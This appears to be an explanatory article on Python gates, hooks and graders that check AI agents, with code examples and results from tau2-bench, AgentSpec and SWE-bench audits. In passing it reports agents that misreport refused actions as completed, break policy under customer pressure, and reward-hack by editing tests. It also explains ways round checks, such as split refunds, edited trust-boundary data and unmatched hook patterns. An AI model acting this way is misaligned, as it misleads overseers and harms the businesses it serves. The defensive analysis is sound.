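# Python scripts as runtime checks on AI agents: limits and failure modes

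## What a checking script does, with a small example

A checking script, or check, is a short program, often written in Python, that sits between an AI agent and the things the agent can change. It examines an action the agent proposes, or the result of the agent's work, and returns a verdict such as allow or reject, pass or fail. Companies use checks on agents that answer customers, edit software or handle payments. Researchers use them to score agents on tests, and developers use the scores to train new models.

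Here, an agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works through a task in many steps and uses tools on the way. A tool is a function that a developer writes and describes to the model, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or issues a refund. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names one function and gives its arguments. The program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the function and adds the output to the conversation. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. Once the output is in the conversation, the model makes another call or stops. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, and one of its example tools issues refunds for lost orders.

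Every action is only text until the harness carries it out, so the harness can still block it. A gate is a check that runs before the harness carries out an action. Some coding agents let users add their own gates as hook scripts. A grader is a check that runs later, on the finished result, and passes, fails or scores it.

Developers also put the rules in the model's instructions, but many tools will carry out any well-formed request, even one that breaks the rules. A cancellation tool of this kind confirms that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if company policy forbids the cancellation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied an airline's support agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and a written company policy. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool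 returning an error. The agent may well report success in such a case, and someone reading the conversation would have no reason to doubt it.

### A gate and a grader for refunds

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function of three inputs:

g(tool name, arguments, recorded state) → {allow, reject}

The recorded state is the database as it stands when the call arrives. The gate reads the database without changing it and calls no other model. For example, a shop's support agent might issue refunds through a tool named `issue_refund`. Under the shop's rules, no refund may exceed 500 dollars, and the refunds on an order may not total more than the customer paid for it. A Python gate for these two rules takes about ten lines.

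```python
LIMIT = 500  # dollars

def gate(tool_name, args, state):
    if tool_name != "issue_refund":
        return "allow"
    order = state["orders"].get(args["order_id"])
    if order is None:
        return "reject"
    if args["amount"] > LIMIT:
        return "reject"
    if order["refunded"] + args["amount"] > order["paid"]:
        return "reject"
    return "allow"
```

The script allows calls to other tools without checking them. For a refund, it looks up the order, rejects the call if the order doesn't exist, and then applies the two rules in turn.

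The grader is a script that runs after the agent has stopped. It compares the order's record with what the person who wrote the test task specified in advance that it should contain.

```python
def grader(orders, order_id, expected):
    order = orders[order_id]
    for field, value in expected.items():
        if order[field] != value:
            return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

Order A17 came to 340 dollars, and the customer has returned a lamp that cost 120. The agent calls `issue_refund` with order A17 and an amount of 120. The gate finds the order and checks that 120 is not above 500. It then checks that total refunds would stay within 340. The shop has refunded nothing on this order so far, so the total would be 120, and the gate returns allow. The harness runs the tool, the `refunded` field in the record goes from 0 to 120, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on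 its way. The grader checks that `refunded` is 120 and returns pass.

Order B42 came to 900 dollars, and the customer wants 620 of it back. The agent calls `issue_refund` with 620. The call passes the gate's earlier checks but exceeds the 500-dollar limit, so the gate returns reject and the tool never runs. The harness sends the model a message that refunds above 500 dollars need a manager. Suppose the agent also has a tool that refers an order to a manager and sets its `status` to "manager_review". The task's author expects `refunded` to be 0 and `status` to be "manager_review". If the agent makes the referral, the grader returns pass. If the agent only writes the customer a note promising 620 dollars, the grader returns fail regardless of the note's wording, because the order's status has not changed.

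The grader is designed not to read the note. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A test in Anthropic's sample task for a support agent checks for a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed", much like the test above.

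Order B42 also shows that a gate stops one action but doesn't control what the agent does next. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues ran, the agent kept looping and triggering the gate, and all five attempts at the task failed.

Working gates are longer than this one but similar in kind. *LedgerAgent* (2026), a system for agents that must follow a company's policy, has 28 such tests, 12 of them for retail. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) covers the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench with 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. Some gates have a third verdict. The permission function in *Agentao* (2026), another harness, returns allow, deny or prompt, where prompt means that a person has to confirm the call. In the shop, that verdict could require a manager to confirm the 620 dollars,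 whether or not the agent asked for confirmation.

### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept lets through an action or a result that the check ought to refuse. A false reject refuses one that it ought to let through. Here are invented counts for 1,000 refund calls in a shop whose gate is not quite right:

| | Gate allows | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate refund (900 calls) | 880 | 20 false rejects |
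| Forbidden refund (100 calls) | 20 false accepts | 80 |

The gate decides 960 of 1,000 calls correctly. A script with the single line `return "allow"` would be right 900 times, because 900 of the calls are legitimate. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a gate. The two error rates are more informative. This gate allows 20 of the 100 forbidden calls (20%) and rejects 20 of the 900 legitimate ones (about 2%).

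Real gates vary widely in how often they block the right calls. Reddy and colleagues compared each call their gates blocked with the benchmark's reference solution. Their gate for cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Their gate for baggage blocked 42 calls, 40 of which appear in the reference solution. The same people wrote both gates for the same benchmark. The audit covers only blocked calls, so it doesn't count false accepts. Counting those would require someone to review the calls a gate allowed.

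Graders make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published research, partly because a grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. Anthropic reports a score of 95% after fixes to the grading, ambiguous tasks and a restrictive harness. Rigid grading therefore explains only part of the increase, but a reader who saw only the 42% would have underestimated the model.

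A developer can always reduce false accepts by allowing more false rejects. Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that let the agent read records but change almost nothing. Attacks that gave the agent hostile instructions directly succeeded 57.9% of the time without the gate and 5.9% with it. The agent's success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The gate applied its policy correctly throughout, but for a customer who wanted a booking changed, the refusal was still a false reject.

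### Why code and not a second model

A developer could instead show the proposed refund to another language model and ask whether the policy permits it. People do this, and for some rules they have to, but code is the better choice for a 500-dollar limit. It returns the same verdict every time for the same call and recorded state, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. Sankar and colleagues replayed the records of their guarded runs and reproduced all 7,720 original decisions. Code also needs less computation. The refund gate does a lookup and a few comparisons, while a second model would add a model call to every action.

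People can also read the script. To check whether a refund of exactly 500 dollars goes through, they can find the line with the `>` sign and see that the gate allows it. On its security blog, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends moving such decisions out of both the model and the application, into one checkpoint that others can audit independently of the application's code, as long as the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A gate of a dozen lines easily meets that condition, but one that has grown to several thousand lines of special cases may not.

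A second model also gets plain facts wrong. Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether their agents had broken the written policy, then audited 88 episodes in which it had flagged a violation. Some flags failed to account for the recorded state. For example, the judge flagged 18 roaming activations that the gate had allowed because the phone line was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements that nobody had put into the coded rules, so the gate could not check them.

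LangChain, which makes software for building agents, warns in its documentation that rule-based checks may miss nuanced violations. A dozen lines of Python can't determine whether an agent was rude to a customer, for example, so there is a fair case for using models. Reddy and colleagues accordingly limit their gates to state-decidable rules, which can be checked using only the call's arguments and the recorded state. Anthropic advises using code for graders where possible and models where necessary. A gate can also be repeatable without being correct, since any mistake in it recurs every time, as happened with the baggage gate.

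### Four ways a check fails

Sankar and colleagues prove that their gate allows a call only when the formal policy does. This guarantee holds only if every call that matters passes through the gate, the formal policy is the right one, and the facts the gate reads are true, not merely claimed by the agent. The gate must also refuse a call whenever its own evaluation runs into an error. An ordinary Python script must meet the same conditions, and it can fail to meet any of them.

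The script may not check every action. The refund gate allows every tool except `issue_refund`, so if the shop later adds a tool that grants store credit, the agent can grant credit without any check. Calls to some other tools never pass through the developer's harness. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and notes that the work is usually complete by the time the application receives the record. A gate on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent writes to the customer. Attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself still succeeded in 30.2% of the guarded customer-service and travel episodes that Sankar and colleagues ran, compared with 41.0% without the gate.

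A check may encode the wrong rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the company's language for writing such rules, gives an example of a refund tool with the same limit. The stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy tests whether the amount is less than 500. The missing equals sign causes a false reject when a refund is exactly 500 dollars. The Python gate handles that case correctly, but it would let the agent refund B42's 620 dollars in two calls of 310. Whether that breaks the shop's rule depends on what the shop meant by "a refund".

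The gate may fail while computing the verdict. If the model leaves out the amount, Python raises an error at `args["amount"]` and the gate returns nothing, so the harness has to decide whether to allow the call. Reddy and colleagues allow it (fail-open), because they did not want bugs in their gates to block legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues refuse it (fail-closed), so that a call is never allowed because evidence is missing. Refusing is the safer default for a tool that pays out money. Neither policy helps when Python accepts a value of the wrong kind and the gate returns a verdict without raising an error.

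A check may also rely on something the agent can change. The refund gate compares the amount with `order["paid"]`. If the same agent also has a tool for correcting order records, it can raise that number first and get an excessive refund past the check. The trust boundary is the line between what the agent can change and what the check relies on. Sankar and colleagues keep the customer's approval outside the agent's control. Their gate accepts only a separate confirmation tied to the exact action, not a note in the conversation claiming that the customer has agreed. Graders need the same care, since a model in training is rewarded according to the grader's verdict and may learn to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A November 2025 background note from NIST, the US standards institute, cites evaluations by the testing organisation METR in which models tried,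 often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

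## Checks that run before an action

The refund gate was only a function, so some program has to call it at the right moment. Many harnesses do this with hooks, which are fixed points where the harness pauses and runs a script the user supplied. Google's *Hooks* documents them for an agent that runs commands and edits files in a sandbox, a separate computing environment for the agent's work.

### The path of one tool call

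Suppose someone asks this agent to summarise a staff file that the company treats as confidential. The model produces a tool call with the name `view_file` and the file's path. Before running it, the harness looks in a configuration file for hooks whose pattern matches the tool's name. It finds one, starts the script and passes it the call as JSON, a text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "tool_call": {
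    "name": "view_file",
    "args": {"path": "/workspace/private/employees.json"}
  },
  "environment_id": "env_xyz789"
}
```

The script reads the JSON, applies its rule and prints a verdict, also in JSON. This version follows one of Google's examples:

```python
import json, sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)["tool_call"]
path = str(call["args"].get("path", ""))

if "/private/" in path:
    verdict = {"decision": "deny",
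               "reason": "Files under /private/ are confidential. "
                         "Use the tables under /public/."}
else:
    verdict = {"decision": "allow"}

print(json.dumps(verdict))
```

The agent waits up to 30 seconds by default for the script to finish. If the verdict is allow, the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. Here the verdict is deny, so the harness skips the call and gives the model an error result containing the reason. The model can then read the public tables or tell the user why it can't open the file. If the script crashes, Google's harness runs the call anyway. Google also supports hooks that run after a tool, but the harness ignores any verdict they return, because the action has already happened.

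A check that refuses an action needs to notify the model promptly. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a gate that refused any booking that broke a project plan. In the first version, the agent learned of a refusal only on its next turn. With Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, the agent's replies presented 70 of 86 refused bookings as completed. When the gate reported refusals within the same turn, the replies presented none of 89 refused bookings as completed.

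A hook can also be a Python function inside the harness. In *Lesson 5*, a tutorial for the agent framework Strands Agents, the developer registers a function that the framework calls before every tool call. The function can cancel the call and send the model a message, or it can pause the agent until a person answers, as it does for file deletions in the tutorial. In another example, the function allows three calls to a weather tool per request and cancels any others.

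A function that keeps a count can enforce rules about a series of calls. The shop could use one to stop the agent from paying out 620 dollars as two refunds of 310. The tutorial's counter returns to zero with each new request, though, so it would not include a refund paid to the same customer the day before. Taking the running total from the order's record would be safer for refunds.

### A check inside the tool

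The developer could also put the rule in the tool:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    if amount > LIMIT:
        raise ValueError("Refunds above 500 dollars need a manager.")
    pay_out(order_id, amount)
```

The model receives the error message much as it would receive the reason from a hook. But the limit also applies to any other program that calls this function, including a second agent in another harness, and nobody has to remember to register a hook.

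However, a developer can put a rule in a tool only if they can change the tool, or wrap it in their own function and give the agent only the wrapper. The rule also applies to everyone who uses the tool, so if managers issue larger refunds through the same function, the function has to check who is calling. A rule that concerns many tools, such as "read a record before changing it", would need a copy in each tool, whereas a single hook could cover them all.

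If a rule concerns only one tool and the developer owns that tool, it is usually better to enforce the rule in the tool itself. After testing gates on tools that already enforced their own rules, Reddy and colleagues similarly advise developers to skip the redundant gate or build the policy into the tool.

### AgentSpec: trigger, predicate, enforcement

With a dozen hooks, each a separate script, it becomes hard to see which rules are in force. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, propose a small language in which every rule has the same layout. Their first example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

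```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger names the event that activates the rule, here an attempted transfer. The check lists one or more predicates, which are true-or-false conditions. The exclamation mark means "not". If every predicate holds, the system applies the enforcement, which here is asking the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family.

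The predicates are ordinary Python functions, so AgentSpec still depends on someone writing `is_to_family_member` correctly. It adds more choice over when a rule applies and what the rule does. A rule can apply before an action, after a change in the agent's surroundings or when the agent finishes. Besides asking the user, it can stop the agent, carry out a different action the developer has specified, or have the language model reconsider its plan. A driving rule, for example, sets a longer following distance when another vehicle is within ten metres, which a check that can only allow or deny an action couldn't do.

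Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. For an agent that runs code, they took 750 risky instructions in 25 categories from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec and wrote 25 rules. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions, but by their counts for each category, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The gap probably comes from two categories in which the agent, on inspection, had not written the fault that the instruction asked for. Without those two, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

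The researchers then acted as the human reviewer for the flagged programs and passed 58 of the 333 as harmless. If the rules had denied the calls without review, those 58 would have been false rejects.

With the rules in place, a household robot agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten hazard categories. Without them, it had completed 79% of the tasks in the worst category, breaking and dropping things. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules. One rule covers 96 of the 250 hazardous cases by stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. In the third test, a self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios, including one where it had previously entered a junction on a red light.

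Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they tested, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The results show that short rules can express such hazards, but they are little evidence of how the rules would handle a hazard nobody thought to list. Evaluating the predicates took a negligible one to three milliseconds, compared with the 10 to 25 seconds the agents needed for a task.

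### The airline tasks of τ²-bench

Stopping bad actions has limited value if the agent then fails at its job. The airline tasks in τ²-bench let researchers measure both whether bad actions are stopped and whether the agent completes its task. The benchmark simulates a shop, an airline and a telecom provider, each with a policy document, a database and a set of tools. A second language model plays the customer. According to *τ²-Bench* (2025), the airline agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's aeroplane mode.

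*MAD-OPD* (2026), a model-training paper that uses the benchmark, explains that the scorer compares the database with a target state at the end of a conversation and requires an exact match. The airline tasks also have a check on what the agent told the customer. Some of the original targets were wrong. The current release has more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks, so scores from different releases are not comparable.

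The airline is well suited to testing gates because its tools allow changes that its policy forbids. Zhang and colleagues point out two warnings in the policy document that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. In the version they used, the agent should leave the database unchanged in 24 of the 50 tasks. If it makes a forbidden change in one of those tasks because a customer demands it, it fails, and a gate that blocks the change may be enough to make it pass.

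### Four gates on fifty tasks

In a paper for a workshop in August 2026, Reddy and colleagues report a test of small Python gates on these tasks. Their agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, with the stronger gpt-4.1 as the customer, and they used the corrected version of the airline tasks. They ran all 50 tasks five times without gates and five times with four gates in place:

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken make the booking eligible.
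- The baggage gate blocks changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change in the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate blocks a change to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

The harness ran the gates in order before each call. The first gate that found a problem blocked the call, and the model received the reason. The gates could read only information that the agent could also have looked up, so they had no access to the target state.

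The agent passed 74 of 250 trials (29.6%) without gates and 105 (42.0%) with them. To estimate how much of this gain of 12.4 percentage points could be due to luck in the choice of tasks, Reddy and colleagues redrew the set of 50 tasks at random 20,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gain each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 4.0 to 21.2 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, but it is unlikely to be zero.

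The researchers then repeated the experiment with 15 new trials per task. The success rate rose 12.3 points, from 30.8% (231 of 750) to 43.1% (323 of 750), so the first result was not due to a lucky set of runs. However, the repeat used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written their gates for this airline's policy and chosen the four after trying others on those tasks. They say a test of unchanged gates on new tasks would be better evidence.

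The gates also made the agent more consistent. A company cares whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time, and τ-bench, the predecessor of this benchmark, introduced a measure for that called pass^k. It estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The score is the average over all tasks. For a task with three successes in five trials, pass^1 is 3/5, pass^2 is 3/10 and pass^5 is zero.

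| Attempts that must all succeed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

The number of tasks that the agent handled correctly every time (last column) more than tripled, from four out of 50 (8.0%) to 13 (26.0%), while its average success rate rose by less than half.

### Where the gain came from

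If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear in the tasks where they blocked something. Reddy and colleagues therefore split the tasks into those where a gate blocked at least one call and those where none did:

| Tasks | No gates | Four gates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate blocked a call (26 tasks) | 18 of 130 (13.8%) | 43 of 130 (33.1%) | +19.2 points |
| No gate blocked a call (24 tasks) | 56 of 120 (46.7%) | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | +5.0 points |
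| All 50 tasks | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | +12.4 points |

The overall gain is the average of the two groups, weighted by their share of the tasks:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

A gate that never blocks a call can't change what the agent does, so the 2.4 points from the second group are presumably noise. The interval for that group, from −5.0 to +14.2 points, includes zero. About ten points is therefore a fairer estimate of the gates' effect than 12.4, though some of that may be noise too, since noise also affects the first group.

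Two thirds of the gated trials in the first group still failed. Blocking a forbidden change keeps the database intact, but many tasks also require a permitted change, which the agent has to work out itself. In the airline task where the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, the agent never found a plan that complied.

The gates worked best against a dishonest customer. In one task, the simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates passed all 16 attempts across gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, while no configuration without gates passed more than one in 16. The gate took the booking's details from the database, so the customer's false information did not affect its result.

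Such figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the same runs, the gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks that the researchers had picked because this kind of failure was common in them. A vendor who demonstrated a gate on only those eight would mislead a buyer about how it performs on the other 42, even though the reported results were real.

### The audit of each gate

Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions, counting a block as false if the reference solution makes the call. They did this for the four gates in the main test and a fifth, for basic-economy tickets, that they had left out of it. They also removed the five gates one at a time from the full set to see how the success rate changed.

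| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct | False | Share correct | Success rate without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Read first | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |

Together, the five gates were right in 257 of 320 blocks, or 80%. This average is misleading because one gate was nearly always wrong.

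The researchers conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. It made half of all the blocks, all of them correct, but the last column only weakly supports their conclusion. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by only 2 points, and removing the passenger gate, which made no errors, raised it by 4. The main result is uncertain by roughly eight points either way, so differences of this size may well be due to chance.

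Some of the "false" blocks may also have been right. The read-first gate blocks a change if the agent has not yet read the record, even when the reference solution makes the same change. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case with their own airline gate. The reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes the flights. The agent tried to change the flights first, which the policy forbids, so the gate was right to block the call, even though the same call appears in the reference solution. Checking blocked calls against reference solutions is a good way to find a broken gate, but someone should read the disputed calls before deleting a rule.

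### Would a warning have done as well?

A gate that gives reasons both prevents the action and informs the model. Reddy and colleagues did not separate these two effects or test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the instructions would have helped as much.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly answers this question. They had the model turn the airline's policy into 16 rules, then applied them in three ways with a larger model, Qwen3-235B. In the first version, the harness added the relevant facts to each record the agent read, along with the rules that already prohibited a change. In the second, it returned a forbidden call once with a warning, but ran it if the agent sent the identical call again. The third was a gate that always refused forbidden calls. They ran each version 100 times.

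| How the rules reached the agent | Success rate | Runs with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document only | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent could override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Refusal | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The success rates of the last three versions are too close to rank, so most of the gain may come from giving the model the right message at the right time. A team that only wants a better success rate might do nearly as well with a clear message.

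The versions differ more in what they let through. After a warning, the agent sent the same call again nine times, and eight of those calls still broke a rule when they ran. Typically, the customer had been pressing the agent. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the booking did not qualify but cancelled it anyway as a gesture of goodwill, because the customer claimed that a colleague had promised it. The zero in the last row is less surprising, since the same 16 rules were used to block calls and to count violations, but preventing every violation is why a company that must not break a rule would use a gate.

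### Cases where a gate adds little

The same study included Qwen3.6-35B, the smaller of the two models. With the gate, its success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference well within chance. The gate had few violations to block, because without it the model broke one of the rules in only 7 of 200 runs, against 24 of 100 for the larger model. A rule about eligibility can't catch most of the model's mistakes, which were wrong flights, payment methods or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed.

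There is little evidence on whether gates matter less as models improve. Across four models that Zhang and colleagues compared, size did not predict how often a model tried to break a rule. A smaller Qwen model did so in 3% of runs, and gpt-4.1-mini in 24%. Reddy and colleagues also ran their four gates with gpt-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model than gpt-4o-mini. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, which blocked calls in 43 of 250 trials, so this model was still attempting forbidden changes. The gain was again concentrated in the tasks where a gate had blocked something, at +33.3 points against −2.5 in the rest. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the interval for the overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, nobody repeated the experiment, and in three tasks the gates blocked calls and the results got worse.

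Gates also add little where the tools already reject forbidden calls. The shop's cancellation tool in τ²-bench, for instance, checks that the order is still pending and returns an error if it isn't. With Reddy and colleagues' gates, passes on eight shop tasks fell from 40 in 64 trials to 37. The difference could be chance, but the researchers trace most of it to a bug in a gate, which kept blocking calls after the agent had corrected them and the tool would have accepted them. A redundant gate can therefore do harm, because it introduces its own errors and has few of the tool's errors to catch. The researchers also tried a gate on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls in which bad calls generally return errors, and it blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

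Gates look better when measured by violations instead of completed tasks, even in the shop. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes gates that a language model compiled from the written policy and a program then checked. It reports that these gates cut the share of rule-breaking changes from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop.

### Actions that never reach the gate

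These figures cover only calls that the harness sent to a check. Google's hooks run only for the agent's built-in tools for executing code and handling files. If a developer adds an `issue_refund` function, no hook runs when the agent calls it, so the developer has to put the check in the function itself or in the program that executes it. The Strands Agents documentation similarly warns that its examples block only the particular calls they test for.

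A hook's configuration can also leave gaps. Google's harness selects hooks by matching a pattern against the tool's name. A developer who wants to guard every change to a file might write `.*_file`, which matches any name ending in "_file". That covers `write_to_file` and `delete_file` but misses `replace_file_content`, which also changes files, so even a flawless gate script would not run for that tool. A safer configuration sends every call to the script, which then allows only the tools on its list.

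*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measured which actions several controls covered by comparing the decisions they recorded with a log of what the operating system did. Each control checked only the actions that passed through the point where its developers had placed it, and other actions took effect without any decision.

On τ²-bench, the agent can change the database only through its tools, and every tool call passes through one function in the benchmark's code. Zhang and colleagues could therefore check every call by replacing that function. An agent with a command line and a network connection has no single function that handles every action unless its developers build one, so the airline results show what pre-action checks can achieve when they cover everything the agent does.

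## Checks that run on the finished result

A gate checks one call at a time, so it can't determine whether the work as a whole is right. An airline agent can follow the policy in every call and still book the wrong flight. A grader checks the finished result. Depending on the task, it may run tests on a program, compare a database with the expected one, inspect files or an application, or search an answer for certain words.

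### Running tests on a code change

Many benchmarks for coding agents follow the design of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes with the developers' own fix, which serves as a reference solution, and the tests that accompanied it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which works roughly like this:

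1. The harness gives the agent the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. The agent doesn't see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code, and the harness saves the edits as a patch, a list of the lines added and removed.
3. The harness adds the hidden tests to the patched project and runs them.
4. The grader checks two lists of tests. Tests on one list fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests on the other list passed before and should still pass.

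```python
def grade(results, must_start_passing, must_keep_passing):
    for test in must_start_passing + must_keep_passing:
        if results.get(test) != "passed":
            return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

A task fails if any test on either list fails or does not run. The second list catches a fix that breaks something else, but only if a test covers what broke. The grader does not check the patch itself, so a slow, insecure or unreadable fix gets the same result as a good one unless a test exposes the difference.

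### Correct fixes that fail

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, and some of the tests fail any other fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and published an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

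OpenAI reports that the flawed tests in the audit "reject functionally correct submissions", although some accounts of the audit describe tests that accept wrong fixes. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails as soon as the tests load. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that weren't specified in the issue. The issue for one task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but the developers had fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

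OpenAI audited problems that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% it found to be flawed is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be other flawed problems outside the audit. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer who had never seen them would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

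OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

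Most of the broken tasks this second audit found had tests that were too strict, or instructions that omitted or contradicted what the tests required, so correct work could fail. In others, the main problem was that incomplete fixes could pass the tests. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Of these 480 tasks, 403 had the kind of defect that makes correct work fail, 56 had the kind that makes a task too easy or lets incomplete work pass, and 21 fit neither group. The 403 include more than 200 tasks where only the grading files changed, and some of those changes may not have altered a verdict.

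Some of the repairs were small. One task asked for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. No agent had passed this task until the engineers added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending, after which all five systems in the comparison solved it. In another task, a correct patch had to edit a sample file that the hidden tests also edited, so the old grader couldn't install its tests and failed the patch. Two models lost 44 runs to such conflicts.

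### Wrong fixes that pass

Audits that start from failed runs mostly find tests that are too strict, because nobody has a reason to look at a run that passed. Finding tests that accept bad results requires a separate search through the runs that passed.

One such false accept came from a task in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the tasks and tests from scratch. The agent had to let users of a small programming language assign values to a list in reverse order. Translated into Python, the agent's patch did this:

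```python
def assign(target, positions, values):
    for i, position in enumerate(positions):
        target[position] = values[i]
```

Writing the values 10, 20, 30 to positions 2, 1, 0 of a three-item `target` correctly gives 30, 20, 10. The official tests covered only cases like this, where the values come from a separate list, so the patch passed. If a user reverses a list into itself, `target` and `values` are the same list, and the loop overwrites some values before reading them. The list 1, 2, 3 then becomes 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1.

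Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for such cases in 4,487 passing runs from five benchmarks. For each run, a language model listed what the task required and wrote extra tests for anything the patch might have missed. A test counted against the patch only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second model agreed that the task's text required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passes were wrong. The figures for three of the benchmarks were:

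| Benchmark | Passing runs | Judged wrong | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (original) | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |

Anyone can confirm the failures by rerunning the tests, but deciding whether the task required the tested behaviour takes judgment, and the totals are sensitive to those decisions. Yao and colleagues also tried a shortcut, reusing tests found on one patch against every other patch for the same task. On DeepSWE this rejected 1,822 passing runs, but the full audit had rejected only about half of those. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

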